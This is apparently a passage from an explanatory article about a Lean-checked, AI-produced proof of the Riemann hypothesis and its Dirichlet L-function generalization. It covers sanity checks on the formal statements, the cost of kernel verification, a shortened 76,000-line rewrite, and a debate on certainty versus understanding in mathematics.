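There is also a way to test the statement without reading the definition of the zeta function. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n above 5,040 satisfies

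σ(n) < e^γ × n × ln ln n,

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and γ is a constant, about 0.577. For n = 10,080 the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right side is about 39,877. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean formalization to prove this inequality, and that the combined proof passed a full comparator run. A mistake that made Mathlib's hypothesis too easy would probably have broken that derivation. Anyone can read the inequality, which mentions only divisors and logarithms.

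The statements about Dirichlet L-functions are the release's own. A Dirichlet L-function changes the zeta function's sum by giving each term a weight, which depends on the remainder when n is divided by a fixed number N. For N = 4, one choice gives weight 1 to numbers with remainder 1, weight −1 to those with remainder 3, and weight 0 to even numbers. A *Dirichlet character*, written χ, is the rule that assigns the weights. Slightly rearranged, one of the three statements is:

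```lean
∀ (N : ℕ) [NeZero N] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N) (z : ℂ),
  DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ z = 0 →
    0 < z.re → z.re < 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

A reader has to decide whether `0 < z.re` should be `0 ≤ z.re`. Take N = 2, with weight 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Removing the even terms from the zeta function leaves

L(s) = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) × ζ(s).

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at every whole multiple of 2πi/ln 2 (about 9.06i), including s = 0. All these zeros have real part 0, so the version with `≤` would be false. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean that the strict inequality is needed, and that s = 0 makes it necessary even when the statement is restricted to *primitive* characters, those that do not come from a smaller N.

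A false statement could not have passed the checkers, so the danger is a slip such as `1 < z.re → z.re < 0`, which would make the theorem empty because no number can meet both conditions. One test for this is to set N = 1. All the weights are then 1, the L-function is the zeta function, and the statement should yield the Riemann hypothesis. With the slip, it would yield nothing. This test can't expose a mistake that affects only larger N.

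The L-functions come from Mathlib, so the release adds only about a dozen new lines to check. An expert can read them in minutes, and Rubinstein has published an argument that they state the hypothesis correctly. They are probably right, but far fewer people have examined them than have examined Mathlib's definitions. They also cover less than the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can suggest, because the release leaves out Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions, for which mathematicians expect the same pattern.

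### The cost of checking

Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that compiling the original code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Few mathematicians own such hardware. Buzzard had likewise needed a borrowed machine to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Rechecking an exported proof takes much less computing than compiling the source. Sutherland put the export online, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 of disk space can run comparator on it. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory.

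The choice of checker makes a large difference. Multiplying the running time by the number of threads gives an upper limit on the processor time each one used:

- nanoda: 27.7 minutes × 80 threads ≈ 37 hours
- con-leche: 3.25 minutes × 64 threads ≈ 3.5 hours

Running multiple threads speeds up checking because a proof that uses an earlier theorem needs only that theorem's statement, so a checker can work on both proofs at once. The official kernel does not get this speedup when it checks an export on a single thread.

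The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or about 3.5 kilobytes per line of source code. De Moura wrote in October that he had seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. At the same rate, a billion lines would produce a file of about 3.5 terabytes, which is more than external checkers can yet handle.

The more compact export format that Lean's developers are working on should help a lot, since even ordinary compression shrinks Sutherland's export to an eighth of its size. Rechecking only what has changed would help most with a library that grows every day, but it would have helped little with Alpöge's proof, because almost everything in it was new.

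### The 76,000-line version

Another remedy is to shorten the proof. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that they could remove at most about 8 percent, and that their reduced version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6 percent of the code, but most of the rest built mathematical tools that the argument needed and Mathlib lacked.

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, produced with colleagues and Claude. Its compact edition is about 76,000 lines long, nearly 230 times shorter than the original. Sernau explained that he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed it up again. This let him combine steps from different files. Some parts needed new arguments.

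The compact edition compiles in one or two hours on a well-equipped home computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled. In Rubinstein's check, all 794 modules compiled, and comparator with its `--paranoid` option took five hours to run all six kernels, including the official one, which all accepted the proof. Rubinstein's computing cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check inside one and got the same result.

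Sernau's version therefore supplies the complete run of the official kernel on exported data that was still missing for the original on 22 November. One small caveat is that the text of the statements is identical in the two releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, and some of the lower-level definitions differ. Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland tested 32 theorems about the statements' conditions under both versions of Mathlib, and all passed. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the meaning has not changed.

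The shorter proof makes more difference to human readers than to proof checkers. Scaling down proportionally from the 250,000-page draft, Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This is probably too low, because code written to be as short as possible packs more into each line. Sernau also released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both editions. According to the documentation, no mathematician has read the whole proof.

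### Certainty and understanding

A week before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote about OpenAI's 722 papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He said that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, he does not *know* a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

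Friedman follows Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing he could still doubt. Friedman illustrates the method with the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute this by picturing a third point soon becomes convinced that there can't be one and sees why. A proof checker similarly rejects every step that does not follow, but its user learns only whether the proof passes, not why the result is true.

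The usual reply is that anyone can repeat the check. Sutherland published the files, their hashes and the commands to run, so a doubter does not have to rely on an authority's standing and can use a different checker on a different computer, or write a new checker. Peer review offers nothing comparable, because a journal's readers cannot repeat the referee's reading.

This answers the objection about relying on authority better than it answers Friedman's point about knowledge. Most people will never run the check, and those who do still rely on a program they probably haven't read. But mathematicians routinely cite published theorems whose proofs they haven't studied. By Friedman's standard they don't know those theorems either, and the evidence for them is often weaker than six kernels accepting the same proof.

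Another proof announced the same day shows that being able to follow a proof is different from being certain it is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also set out to prove the generalized hypothesis. A specialist had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil noted that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. People could follow Masullo's argument, but nobody could be sure it worked. They could be sure that Alpöge's proof worked, but Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end.

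People have begun to work out how it goes. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes three stages:

1. Deep results from number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The bound is only slightly larger than √x, and it holds on ranges of x as far out as one likes.
2. A zero with real part above ½ would make those sums exceed the bound somewhere on these ranges, so there is no such zero.
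3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each remaining zero to the left of the line with one to the right. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left.

Mathematicians understand the last two stages well, and Naskręcki's guide reports separate machine checks of the step from the bound to the hypothesis. The difficulty is in the first stage. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, wrote a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. His draft of 22 November reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses without fully proving any of them. The Lean code proves the bound with no open assumptions, so the theorem does not depend on these gaps in the written explanation.
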